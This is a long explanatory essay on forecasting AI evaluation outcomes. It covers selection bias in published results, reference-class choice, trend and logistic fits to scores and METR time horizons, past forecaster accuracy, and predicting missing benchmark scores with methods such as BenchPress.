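OpenAI announced its decision to shelve a model on safety grounds, so forecasters can now add one failure to the record. Free Press Journal calls such decisions rare among major developers. Most candidates may pass, or developers may usually fix or drop the others without telling anyone. Release dates can help a little in telling which explanation is right. If a developer is known to finish one candidate each quarter and releases one each quarter, few candidates can have failed.

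### Items that earlier models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-written items in more than a hundred subjects. Contributors had to test each item on several leading models before submitting it. The item went to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 items reached the reviewers.

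Some of those failures were bad luck, so the same models should do better on a second try. This is called regression to the mean. Results picked for being extreme tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 500 draft items and no chance of solving another 500. On a fresh draw of such items, it would score 30% on average. If the designers keep only the items it fails on one attempt, they will have about 200 of the easier items and all 500 of the harder ones. The model scored zero on those 700 items. If it tries them again, it will solve about 120, or 17%, even though its ability hasn't improved.

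The rebound shrinks when designers filter with more models. If three equally able models attempt the items independently, only 32 of the easier items survive, and a second try would score about 4%. A new model that tends to fail different items could do much better. If its successes were unrelated to the earlier models' failures, it would score the full 30%.

The earlier models' scores therefore underestimate how well the next model will do. A forecaster should exclude the results that the designers used to choose the items. She should also expect a new model to score somewhat higher even if it is only as able as the earlier ones, and shouldn't treat that rise as a trend.

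Filtering also raises the share of faulty items, since models usually "fail" an item whose official answer is wrong. If 2% of the 70,000 attempts had involved wrong official answers and the models had failed all of them, they would have made up 11% of the 13,000 items sent to reviewers.

### Evaluations that drop out of use

Designers often retire or replace an evaluation once models solve nearly all of it. A forecaster who relies on the evaluations still in use will then underestimate how quickly models start passing new ones.

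Suppose that at the start of a year no model has passed any of 20 evaluations. By the end of the year, models have passed eight, and designers have retired six of those eight. A forecaster who looks only at the 14 remaining evaluations would calculate that models passed two of them, or 14%, when models actually passed 8 of the original 20, or 40%. She can avoid this error by tracking every evaluation on a list made at the start of the year, including those later retired.

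### Which earlier models count

Forecasters also select models when they decide which ones to include in the record. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with 188 models and kept 84, mostly by requiring at least 15 scores per model. A stricter rule would have left 41. Their prediction errors changed little under the different rules, but all the rules favoured popular, widely tested models. Models that few people test may be harder to predict.

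Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class we choose. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the record of ten models, suppose again that developer X built the last three models, which all passed, and one earlier model, which failed, while developer Y built the other six. Laplace's rule gives very different forecasts for Y's next model depending on which of these models we count.

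| Earlier models counted | Passes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3 of 10 | 33% |
| Y's models | 0 of 6 | 12.5% |
| The last three released | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Y's models among the last three | 0 of 0 | 50% |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rules out the last row, which has no data. It doesn't settle the choice between Y's models and recent models, because neither class contains the other and their overlap is empty. It also leaves open how many results make a statistic reliable.

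Another approach is to use whichever class would have given the best forecasts so far. This is sensible with a long record, but with ten results it repeats the problem of choosing among variants. If a forecaster tries 20 worthless definitions of the class, and each independently has a 5% chance of fitting the record well by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Fixing the definition in advance prevents this, but it doesn't show that the definition is good.

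Partial pooling, as in the hierarchical model for X and Y, avoids having to choose between full pooling and none, but someone still has to decide which labels, such as developer or release date, to include.

Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. He answers that conditional probability is the basic notion. On this view, Y's next model has a probability of passing only relative to a description of it. This explains why the rows of the table don't contradict each other, but a developer deciding whether to prepare safeguards still has to act on one number.

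The forecaster should condition on everything she knows that plausibly affects the result, then check how much the forecast changes under other reasonable choices of reference class. If every class gives between 30% and 40%, the choice hardly matters. The estimates in the table range from 12.5% to 80%, so the ten results aren't enough to determine the forecast.

### Putting the selection into the likelihood

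The usual likelihood is the probability of the results at each pass rate. When results have been selected, we should instead use their probability given that they were selected. *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* (2026) gives the general form, which multiplies the probability of a result by its chance of selection and divides by the overall chance of selection. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews methods of this kind, including some for estimating how good a "winner" really is.

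If developers publish every pass and a share r of the failures, the correction takes three steps.

1. A randomly chosen model passes and gets published with probability p. It fails and gets published with probability r(1 − p).
2. The chance that its result gets published at all is the sum, D = p + r(1 − p).
3. A published result is therefore a pass with probability p/D and a failure with probability r(1 − p)/D. For A published passes and B published failures, the likelihood is

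(p/D)ᴬ × (r(1 − p)/D)ᴮ

When r = 1, D is 1 and we are back to pᴬ(1 − p)ᴮ.

To work the 71% example backwards, divide the two probabilities in step 3. The published odds of a pass are p/(r(1 − p)), so

true odds = r × published odds

The published odds are 50 to 20, or 2.5. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 1, which is a pass rate of 50%.

When the record is short, we replace the usual likelihood in the updating rule with the corrected one. Suppose developers have published five passes and two failures. Laplace's rule gives the next model a 6/9 chance of passing, or 67%. With the same uniform prior and r = 0.4, the corrected forecast is about 52%.

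When each reported result is the best of k independent variants, the probability of a pass is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which replaces p in the likelihood. If 83% of reported results are passes and each is the best of five, the pass rate for a single variant is 30%. When testers choose a reference model by a known procedure, Gnedin's slot rules already account for that selection. If a developer releases only models that pass, r is zero and p/D equals 1 at every pass rate, so the likelihood is flat and the forecast stays at the prior.

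### When the record can't supply the missing number

All these corrections depend on how the results were selected, which forecasters usually can't determine from the published results. Let r be the chance that a developer publishes a failure divided by the chance that it publishes a pass. A published pass rate of 71% fits a true rate of 71% with r = 1, a true rate of 50% with r = 0.4, and a true rate of 20% with r = 0.1. Even unlimited published results couldn't distinguish these three cases. If the forecaster is sure that developers never publish failures more readily than passes, she can still treat 71% as an upper limit on the true rate.

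The number of hidden variants is just as hard to determine. If 83% of reported results are passes, the pass rate for a single variant could be 59% with two variants per result or 16% with ten. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand at each level of correlation between the variants' scores, instead of estimating the number. For the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the lead withstands 27 variants only if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for other quantities that the selection may have distorted. Outsiders can't check either condition. Hidden variants may be a minor concern on crowded leaderboards, though, because 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers were too small to be convincing even assuming no hidden variants.

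An outside tester could estimate r by testing models regardless of what their developers had published. If 20 of 40 models passed, and the developers had published results for all 20 passes and eight of the 20 failures, r would be about 0.4. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds that just one party had reported results for 98.2% of 49,865 model-evaluation pairs, which leaves only about 900 pairs for this kind of comparison.

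Developers could supply the number more easily. If they publish every pass, they only need to say how many models took the test, because any model without a published result failed. With five published passes, two published failures and a total of ten models, the other three must have failed, and Laplace's rule gives 6/12, or 50%. For variants, Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer fixed the set before seeing any scores. They warn that a declared number doesn't prove the developer kept to it.

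*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers testing for dangerous abilities publicly register, in advance, what evidence would indicate a substantial rise in risk. If developers also listed the tests they planned to run, readers could see when a result was missing. The equivalent for release decisions would be a count of every candidate model that reached final safety testing, including those the developer retrained or abandoned.

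## Forecasting from the trend in scores

A count of passes leaves out the order of the results. If seven models fail and the next three pass, Laplace's rule gives the eleventh a 33% chance of passing. The simplest way to account for the order is to drop the older results. Laplace's rule gives 4/5, or 80%, when applied to only the last three models.

Discounting is more gradual. The latest result gets a weight of 1, the one before it 0.7, the one before that 0.49, and so on. The three passes then add up to 2.19 and the seven failures to 1.05, so the forecast is

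(2.19 + 1)/(3.24 + 2) = 61%

Discounting also limits the total weight of the record. With a factor of 0.7, even an endless record counts as only 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3, models. After 100 failures in a row, the forecast chance of a pass is still 1/5.3, or 19%, compared with 1% if every failure counts equally. A forecaster who discounts heavily therefore keeps relying on her prior however long the record grows, and 50% is a poor starting point for a hard evaluation. With the Beta prior worth one imaginary pass and 19 failures, the same 100 failures give 4%.

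### Choosing the window

The forecast ranges from 33% to 80% depending on the window or discount factor the forecaster chooses. She could pick the rule that would have predicted the ten results best. By Brier score, that is a window of two (0.155), followed by a window of three (0.174), discounting at 0.7 (0.187) and the full count (0.249). But this record contains only one change, from failing to passing, and any rule that quickly drops or discounts older results looks good after a single lasting change.

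A better reason for a short window is that models improve quickly compared with the noise in each result. Suppose scores rise by 3 points per release and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average of the last w scores is then expected to be 3(w + 1)/2 points below the next model's expected score, and its random error has a standard deviation of 8/√w points. Together, these produce a typical error of 8.5 points with one model, 7.2 with two, 7.6 with three and 16.7 with all ten.

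There is some direct evidence that old models predict new ones poorly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used earlier models as references to predict the capability of models released in early 2026. On science tasks, the prediction error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. The gap in time also reduced accuracy when the paper predicted older models from newer ones.

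A known change, such as a new harness or training method, can also justify starting the window at the date of the change. The forecaster should fix the window before seeing the new result, because choosing among windows afterwards raises the reference class problem again.

### A curve of passing against release date

Instead of dropping old results, the forecaster can fit a logistic curve to all of them:

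chance of passing = 1/(1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here t is the release date, m is the release date at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and b is the slope, or how much the log-odds of passing rise per unit of time. The usual method is to choose the b and m that make the observed results most probable.

This method doesn't work on the ten models. Suppose they are numbered 1 to 10, with even gaps between releases, and m is 7.5, between the last failure and the first pass. The probability of the ten results is then 21% with b = 1, 48% with b = 2 and 99% with b = 10. A steeper curve always fits better, so there is no finite best slope. Statisticians call this complete separation, and it happens whenever every failure comes before every pass. Software may stop at a very large slope and report that the eleventh model is almost certain to pass, which is far too confident after ten results.

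A prior on the slope fixes this by making extreme slopes improbable. Suppose the forecaster uses a normal prior for b with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.69, so that a slope one standard deviation above zero doubles the odds with each release. If she has a flat prior on the log-odds at any given date and averages over all the curves, the eleventh model has about a 92% chance of passing. If she halves the standard deviation, the chance drops to about 77%. The ten results are strong evidence against a flat curve but barely distinguish a steep curve from a very steep one, so their relative weights depend mostly on the prior. She could base the prior on how quickly models went from failing to passing on earlier evaluations.

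### From a score to the chance of passing

Scores contain more information than pass/fail results. If the pass mark is 70, models that scored 20 and 69 both failed, but the next model is much more likely to pass if the previous one scored 69. The forecaster can fit a line to the earlier models' scores by release date, extend it to the new model's release date, and estimate how likely the new score is to reach the pass mark.

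Suppose the trend line predicts a score of 62, with a standard error of 8, and the pass mark is 70. The mark is one standard error above the prediction, so under a normal distribution the model has about a 16% chance of passing. The same forecast gives a 60% chance of reaching a mark of 60. If the true standard error were 4, the chance of reaching 70 would be only 2%, so a forecaster who misjudges the error can get the probability badly wrong even with a good line.

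The error has to cover the uncertainty in the line as well as the scatter around it. With n earlier scores that scatter around the line with standard deviation s, the standard error of a forecast for date t is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − average date)²/sum of squared deviations from the average date)

For ten evenly spaced models, the square root is 1.21 for the next release, so a scatter of 6.6 points gives the error of 8 points. For the tenth release from now, the error is 12.6 points, even if the trend stays straight. The forecaster has also estimated the scatter from only ten scores, and allowing for that with a t distribution raises the 16% to 17%.

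### S-shaped curves and ceilings

A straight line can't be right near the ends of the scale. A forecast of 95% with an error of 8 points implies a 27% chance of a score above 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore uses an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the evaluation's difficulty, and α is larger when the items are similarly difficult. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the score between 0% and 100%. The reasoning is that scores rise roughly in line with capability, except when the evaluation is much too hard or too easy. The formula assumes that a single number can describe capability, which the paper says is false.

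If capability rises steadily, so do the log-odds of the score. A score that starts at 5% and gains one unit of log-odds every six months goes to 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and then 89%. The gains in percentage points grow and then shrink, even though capability rises at a constant pace. Fitting a straight line to the first three scores therefore gives too low a prediction for the fourth, and extending a line through the middle scores gives too high a prediction for the last.

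Some evaluations have a ceiling below 100%, for example because of wrong answer keys. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted ceilings to the best score at each date and found 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and an impossible 104% for HumanEval, a programming test. The paper compared curves by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. On MMLU, the AIC was 25.9 for the logistic curve, 26.1 for the Gompertz, a lopsided S-curve, and 27.0 for a straight line, so the data hardly favour any of them. A forecaster who treated the 94% ceiling as exact would give every future model no chance of reaching 95%. It is safer to leave some probability for higher ceilings, or to look for the faulty items.

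### When the slope seems to change

A curve that fits past scores well will still forecast badly if the pace of progress changes. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's time horizons, including a separate component for reasoning. These curves fitted the existing data better than METR's exponential, but they also had more parameters. The two forecasts nearly agree until about July 2026 and then diverge, so in February 2026 nobody could have told from the data which one to trust.

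METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which is evidence against growth having already levelled off. But METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the new results do not simply continue the old series.

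A trend in time horizons can appear to change slope because of the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of models that improves steadily would seem to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes and slow down afterwards.

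A result far above the trend can also come from noise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The model looked far ahead of the trend, but a forecaster who steepened her trend line because of it would have been relying on a very uncertain estimate.

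The trend also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a METR report on Anthropic. The report concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Thezvi accepts that the results of public models alone could instead be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain, but most forecasters can't see those models' results.

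### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Two sets of forecasts from early 2025 covered some of the same evaluations. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict a model's Chatbot Arena Elo rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its evaluation score from that rating.

They first tested the method on 38 older models, fitting it to earlier releases and predicting the best scores among later ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. But some of the test periods were only two months long, while the real forecasts were for 11 months ahead.

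The other set of forecasts came from an AI Digest survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Respondents could use any method. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which sharply raised two of the starting scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results.

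| Evaluation | Best score at the start, including o3 | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

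For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the table gives the trend forecast for models with the best available harnesses. For models with a simple harness, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. Their RE-Bench forecast assumed little work on the harness. RE-Bench is scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is a human expert baseline.

The survey did well. Its median forecast missed by an average of 10 percentage points on the four evaluations scored in percentages, while assuming no further progress would have missed by 30. Respondents could also give 80% intervals. On average over the five evaluations, 81% of these intervals contained the result, with a low of 70% on Cybench and a high of 87% on SWE-bench Verified. That average is close to the ideal 80%, but there were only five results, all from one year, and all of them depended on how quickly the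 same developers improved their models.

### Errors in the trend and errors in the evaluation

Trend forecasting failed most clearly on Cybench, where the two-step method's forecast was 16 points too low and the survey's median forecast was 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they fitted their curves mostly to models from before the reasoning era, so progress might be faster than they predicted. Respondents' reasoning also contributed to the survey's error. Epoch AI read their explanations and found that some had not extrapolated the existing trend, while others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

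On RE-Bench, the two-step method expected the best score to reach 1 around December 2026, but models reached it about a year earlier. The method's 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date, but an interval of almost eight years is a weak test of the method. The recorded result also covers only five of the seven tasks. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) had the same omission in its May update, which took the leading score from a graph. The trend probably accounts for most of the error, because the difference between 0.73 and 1.13 is so large.

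OSWorld is harder to judge because its maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and kept revising the instructions. About a tenth of the tasks also use live web data. Epoch AI first recorded the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the survey's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. It is unclear how much of that error came from misjudging the models.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath may have been partly luck. OpenAI reported the starting score of 24%, but Epoch AI measured the final score of 40.7%, and its own best result for o3 was 18.7%. The median respondent expected a rise of 16 points from OpenAI's figure, while the best score in Epoch AI's measurements rose by 22 points. Respondents may therefore have underestimated progress and started from too high a score, two errors that largely offset each other. The single o3 result also moved respondents'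 median from about 30% below the final score to about 10% above it.

On SWE-bench Verified, both forecasts were 6 to 7 points too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty items were the reason, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the items were faulty. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 then found flawed tests in about 16% of the items, so faulty items are a more likely explanation than they seemed at the time.

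### Panels that expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), and has mostly found that their forecasts were too low. It ran a tournament with 169 participants from June to October 2022, according to its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

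In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a newer panel to predict the best accuracy AI models would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. FRI notes that the problem set changes over time, so later scores could be lower, but the best score for 2026 will be at least 33%.

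A reader's comment under the same article points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one of them solved five or more would be 39%. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but anyone forecasting the best score on a short test should also allow for the top model having been lucky.

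The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest METR time horizon by the end of 2026, measured at 80% success rather than 50%. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. From a starting value of 1.5 hours, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median with more than seven months of the year left.

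If the horizon doubled every four months from 1.5 hours on 20 April, it would reach 6.4 hours by the end of December. The experts forecast only 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. The final value was not yet known in late November, and METR's longer tasks may make it difficult to compare with the forecasts.

Steeper trends have produced forecasts that were too high. The scenario *AI 2027* included a curve on which growth itself accelerates. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read from its graph an 80% horizon of four hours for the end of 2025. That was much too high, since FRI's starting value in April 2026 was 1.5 hours.

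Trends are easier to extend for a quantity that changes smoothly within a single training run. In August 2026, *Meta Models* (2026) fixed its forecast of a model's training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. All 14 later measurements came from one run and fell inside the forecast's 90% intervals. That run crashed about 15% of the way through its planned training, so the forecast for the finished model remains untested.

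### The August 2026 audit

Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach various milestones but audited the evidence instead. Using public records up to 12 August 2026, Costa found that few systems had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon, that versions of an evaluation could differ in scale, and that most measurements came from METR.

The lack of compute data is a reason to use release dates instead, as Pimpale and colleagues did, and Costa accepts that such a model can be useful. A change of version is a more serious problem because it can look like a change in the pace of AI progress. With Costa's slope of 1.206 between METR's old and new versions, horizons that doubled every 5.5 months on the old version would double every 5.5/1.206 = 4.6 months on the new one.

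In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimated doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Their reasons included new models, further analysis and the faster trend on METR's new version. The version change alone could account for most of that revision. The converted doubling time ranges from 4.0 to 5.4 months across the slope's 95% interval.

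Costa recommends that a dated forecast state the following:

- what it predicts, and for which systems
- the evaluation's version, and how old scores convert to it
- the configuration and the scoring method
- which systems have data on both the predictor and the result
- how far the measurements depend on the same sources
- a frozen test of the method on results it has not seen

The audit is limited because developers may hold better data privately. The comparison of METR's versions also treats the old horizons as exact. Errors in them would usually make the fitted slope too shallow, so the true difference may be larger.

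If METR's tasks favour AI, the trend in scores may still predict the next result on those tasks, as with contaminated items, but it could badly overstate what a model can do elsewhere. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has happened, because the length of real research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

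A forecaster can include this kind of doubt in her error. Suppose she predicts a score of 62 from the trend, with an error of 8 points, but the pass mark of 70 applies to a new version of the evaluation. If she thinks converting scores between the versions adds an independent error of 6 points, the total error is √(8² + 6²) = 10 points, and the chance of passing rises from 16% to 21%.

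## Forecasting from other evaluations and from a new model's first results

A trend line based on release dates gives the same forecast for any two models released on the same day. A forecaster often knows more than the date, because developers publish dozens of scores with a new model, and testers can try a few items before paying for a full run. These results can show that the new model is unusually strong or weak for its time.

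### One or two numbers per model

Scores on different evaluations tend to rise together. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note, for example, that scores on SWE-bench Verified correlate strongly with scores on two sets of mathematics problems. If one underlying ability drives all three, a model's scores on two of them give an estimate of that ability, which predicts its score on the third.

Suppose earlier models' log-odds average 0 on evaluation X, with a standard deviation of 1, and average −2 on the harder evaluation Y, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A new model scores 73% on X, which is one standard deviation above average. If it is also one standard deviation above average on Y, its log-odds there are −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, a score of 38%. If the correlation between the two evaluations is only 0.8, its expected position on Y is 0.8 standard deviations above average, which gives a score of 31%.

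Several groups had looked for such dimensions before 2026, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos recount. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in 27 tasks, while Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that one factor explained 85% of the variance among 591 models on 12 evaluations. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used such dimensions for forecasting and called their approach "observational scaling laws". They measured models' capabilities from a fixed set of standard evaluations, then fitted a separate formula to predict each further task. This requires results for nearly every model on the same standard set, which is rare in current public data.

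The kind of S-shaped curve that forecasters use for whole evaluations also works for single items. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted such curves using an ability for each of 18 leading models and a difficulty and steepness for each item. The curves reproduced 88% to 92% of the right and wrong answers. However, they were fitted to those same answers, and some were easy to reproduce because many items were far too simple or too hard for most of the models.

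A single number per model also misses how rankings can change with the scoring method. Li and colleagues ranked the models by correct answers alone, and again by the scores a reward model (an AI trained to predict which answers people prefer) gave their open-ended answers. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.77 for coding and only 0.57 for mathematics.

### Filling in a table of scores

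Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress, a general predictor that starts from a table of 84 models by 133 evaluations. Public sources fill only 2,604 of the cells (23.3%), and BenchPress predicts the rest in four steps.

1. Convert each percentage s to log-odds, log(s/(100 − s)). A rise from 90% to 95% then counts as 0.75 and a rise from 50% to 55% as 0.20.
2. Standardise each evaluation's column, so that its known scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
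3. Start from the model's average standardised score and add a correction, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The two u's belong to the model and the two v's to the evaluation. The program solves for the u's with the v's held fixed, then the reverse, and repeats until the predictions fit the known cells. A small penalty discourages large values.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1 to get a percentage.

The average in step 3 can mislead by itself. If only leading models have taken an evaluation, an average result on it is impressive, but step 2 turns that result into a zero, which the correction has to make up for.

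A correction made of two such products has rank 2. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the rank using a simpler method for completing tables, which had the lowest errors on hidden scores at rank 2. Rank 2 was still best on the log-odds scale when they removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one's remaining scores from older models and two thirds of its own scores.

They also looked at blocks of the table with no gaps, where two dimensions always explained more than 90% of the variance. Some of these blocks are too small to be much of a test. One has 13 evaluations but only six models, and once each evaluation's average is removed, six models can differ in at most five dimensions. In a more informative block of 11 models and seven evaluations, one dimension explained 78% of the variance and two explained 91%.

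The first dimension is close to general capability, and all 133 evaluations contribute to it in the same direction. The second separates kinds of work, with long documents and coding towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other. The second dimension doesn't measure overall strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above the much stronger GPT-5.5 on it.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. The choice of algorithm made little difference. The 15 most accurate versions they tried all had median errors between 4.62 and 4.67 points, though some left up to 40% of the cells blank.

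A median error is smaller than the standard deviation of the errors, so a forecaster has to convert it before calculating the chance of a pass. If the errors were normally distributed, a median of 4.6 points would correspond to a standard deviation of 6.9, and a model with a predicted score of 62 would have a 12% chance of reaching a pass mark of 70. BenchPress makes more large errors than a normal distribution would predict, so this calculation is least reliable for pass marks far from the predicted score.

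### Twenty-seven new models

Hiding scores at random is an easy test because the table still contains models released after the one being predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore tested 27 models released from early 2025 through November, when GPT-5.1 came out. They predicted each model's scores using only earlier models and one, five or ten of its own scores, chosen at random. The median error for the typical model was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

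Part of that fall occurs because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 40 known scores, revealing ten puts ten zeros among the 40 errors, so the median of all 40 is the 33rd percentile of the errors on the 30 scores that were actually predicted. The last column below corrects for this, assuming 40 scores per model and normally distributed errors.

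| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Approximate median for the hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 4.0 |

The first few scores still help a great deal, but going from five to ten helps less than the reported figures suggest. All 27 models had more than 20 known scores, so the test is also weak evidence about models that few people evaluate. The cut-off applied to the older models' release dates, so some of their scores may have been published after it.

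A tester who can choose which scores to obtain may do better. With results on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, BenchPress reproduced the rest of the table with a median error of 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for a cheaper set of five. Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked both sets because they worked well on this table, and they again counted the known scores as having zero error, so neither figure estimates the error on future models.

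If a pass means beating a reference model, the forecaster needs to know which model will score higher more than what each will score. With half of each model's scores hidden, BenchPress ordered 83.8% of pairs of models correctly on a given evaluation, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. The 83.8% figure is the safer guide because a forecaster doesn't know the true gap in advance.

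### When the predictions fail

BenchPress's typical error was about 40 times as large for the least predictable model as for the most predictable one. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of the table and measured how the errors changed. Predictions got worse when an evaluation had few known scores, or when they removed the evaluations most strongly correlated with it. Predictions also got worse when a model had few known scores or no close match among the other models.

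The age of the comparison models also mattered. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted the models by release date, revealed three scores for each model in the newest third, and predicted their other scores from either the oldest third or the middle third. The middle third gave better predictions (p = 0.002). Strong new models may be far outside the range of the oldest ones, so the program would have to extrapolate from much weaker systems.

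Removing models from the same developer had no clear effect. The p-values were 0.011 for percentage errors and 0.094 for errors in points, against a threshold of 0.01, so the result is weak evidence that developers don't matter. Once a few of the new model's scores are known, another company's model of similar ability may be able to replace the missing ones.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second program that can partly predict BenchPress's errors from the amount of data behind each prediction and the disagreement among several methods. For the fifth of predictions that it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. A tester could use these ratings to decide which evaluations to skip and which to run.

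The method cannot predict a change that affects only one evaluation. If a developer trains a model specifically for that evaluation, or the evaluation's answers leak into the training data, the model's other scores may look ordinary.

### Asking a language model for the forecast

A language model can also make the forecast. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of the five models most similar to the target and asked it for the missing score. Its median error was 3.50 points when the prompt included the names of the models and evaluations, and 4.70 when it did not. BenchPress, which never uses names, had an error of 4.63 on the same scores.

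Names may help GPT-5.5 because its training data contained useful information about a model or evaluation, or because it memorized the published score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suspect that memorization plays a part. GPT-5.5 can't have memorized a score that nobody has measured, so a forecaster working on a new model should expect an error closer to 4.70 until someone tests GPT-5.5 on results published after its training.

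Sometimes the evaluation is also new and has no results. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict scores from written descriptions of the task and test conditions, with the name of the dataset removed. They collected 2,290 descriptions with the scores that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had received. GPT-5's predictions had a mean error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. The 2025 results came after GPT-5's training data ended, so memory probably doesn't explain its advantage.

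Seven doctoral students made 140 of the same predictions, with a mean error of 19.6 points. GPT-5 did better on those cases. The students' task was hard, since guessing the average on those cases gave a mean error of 21.7 points.

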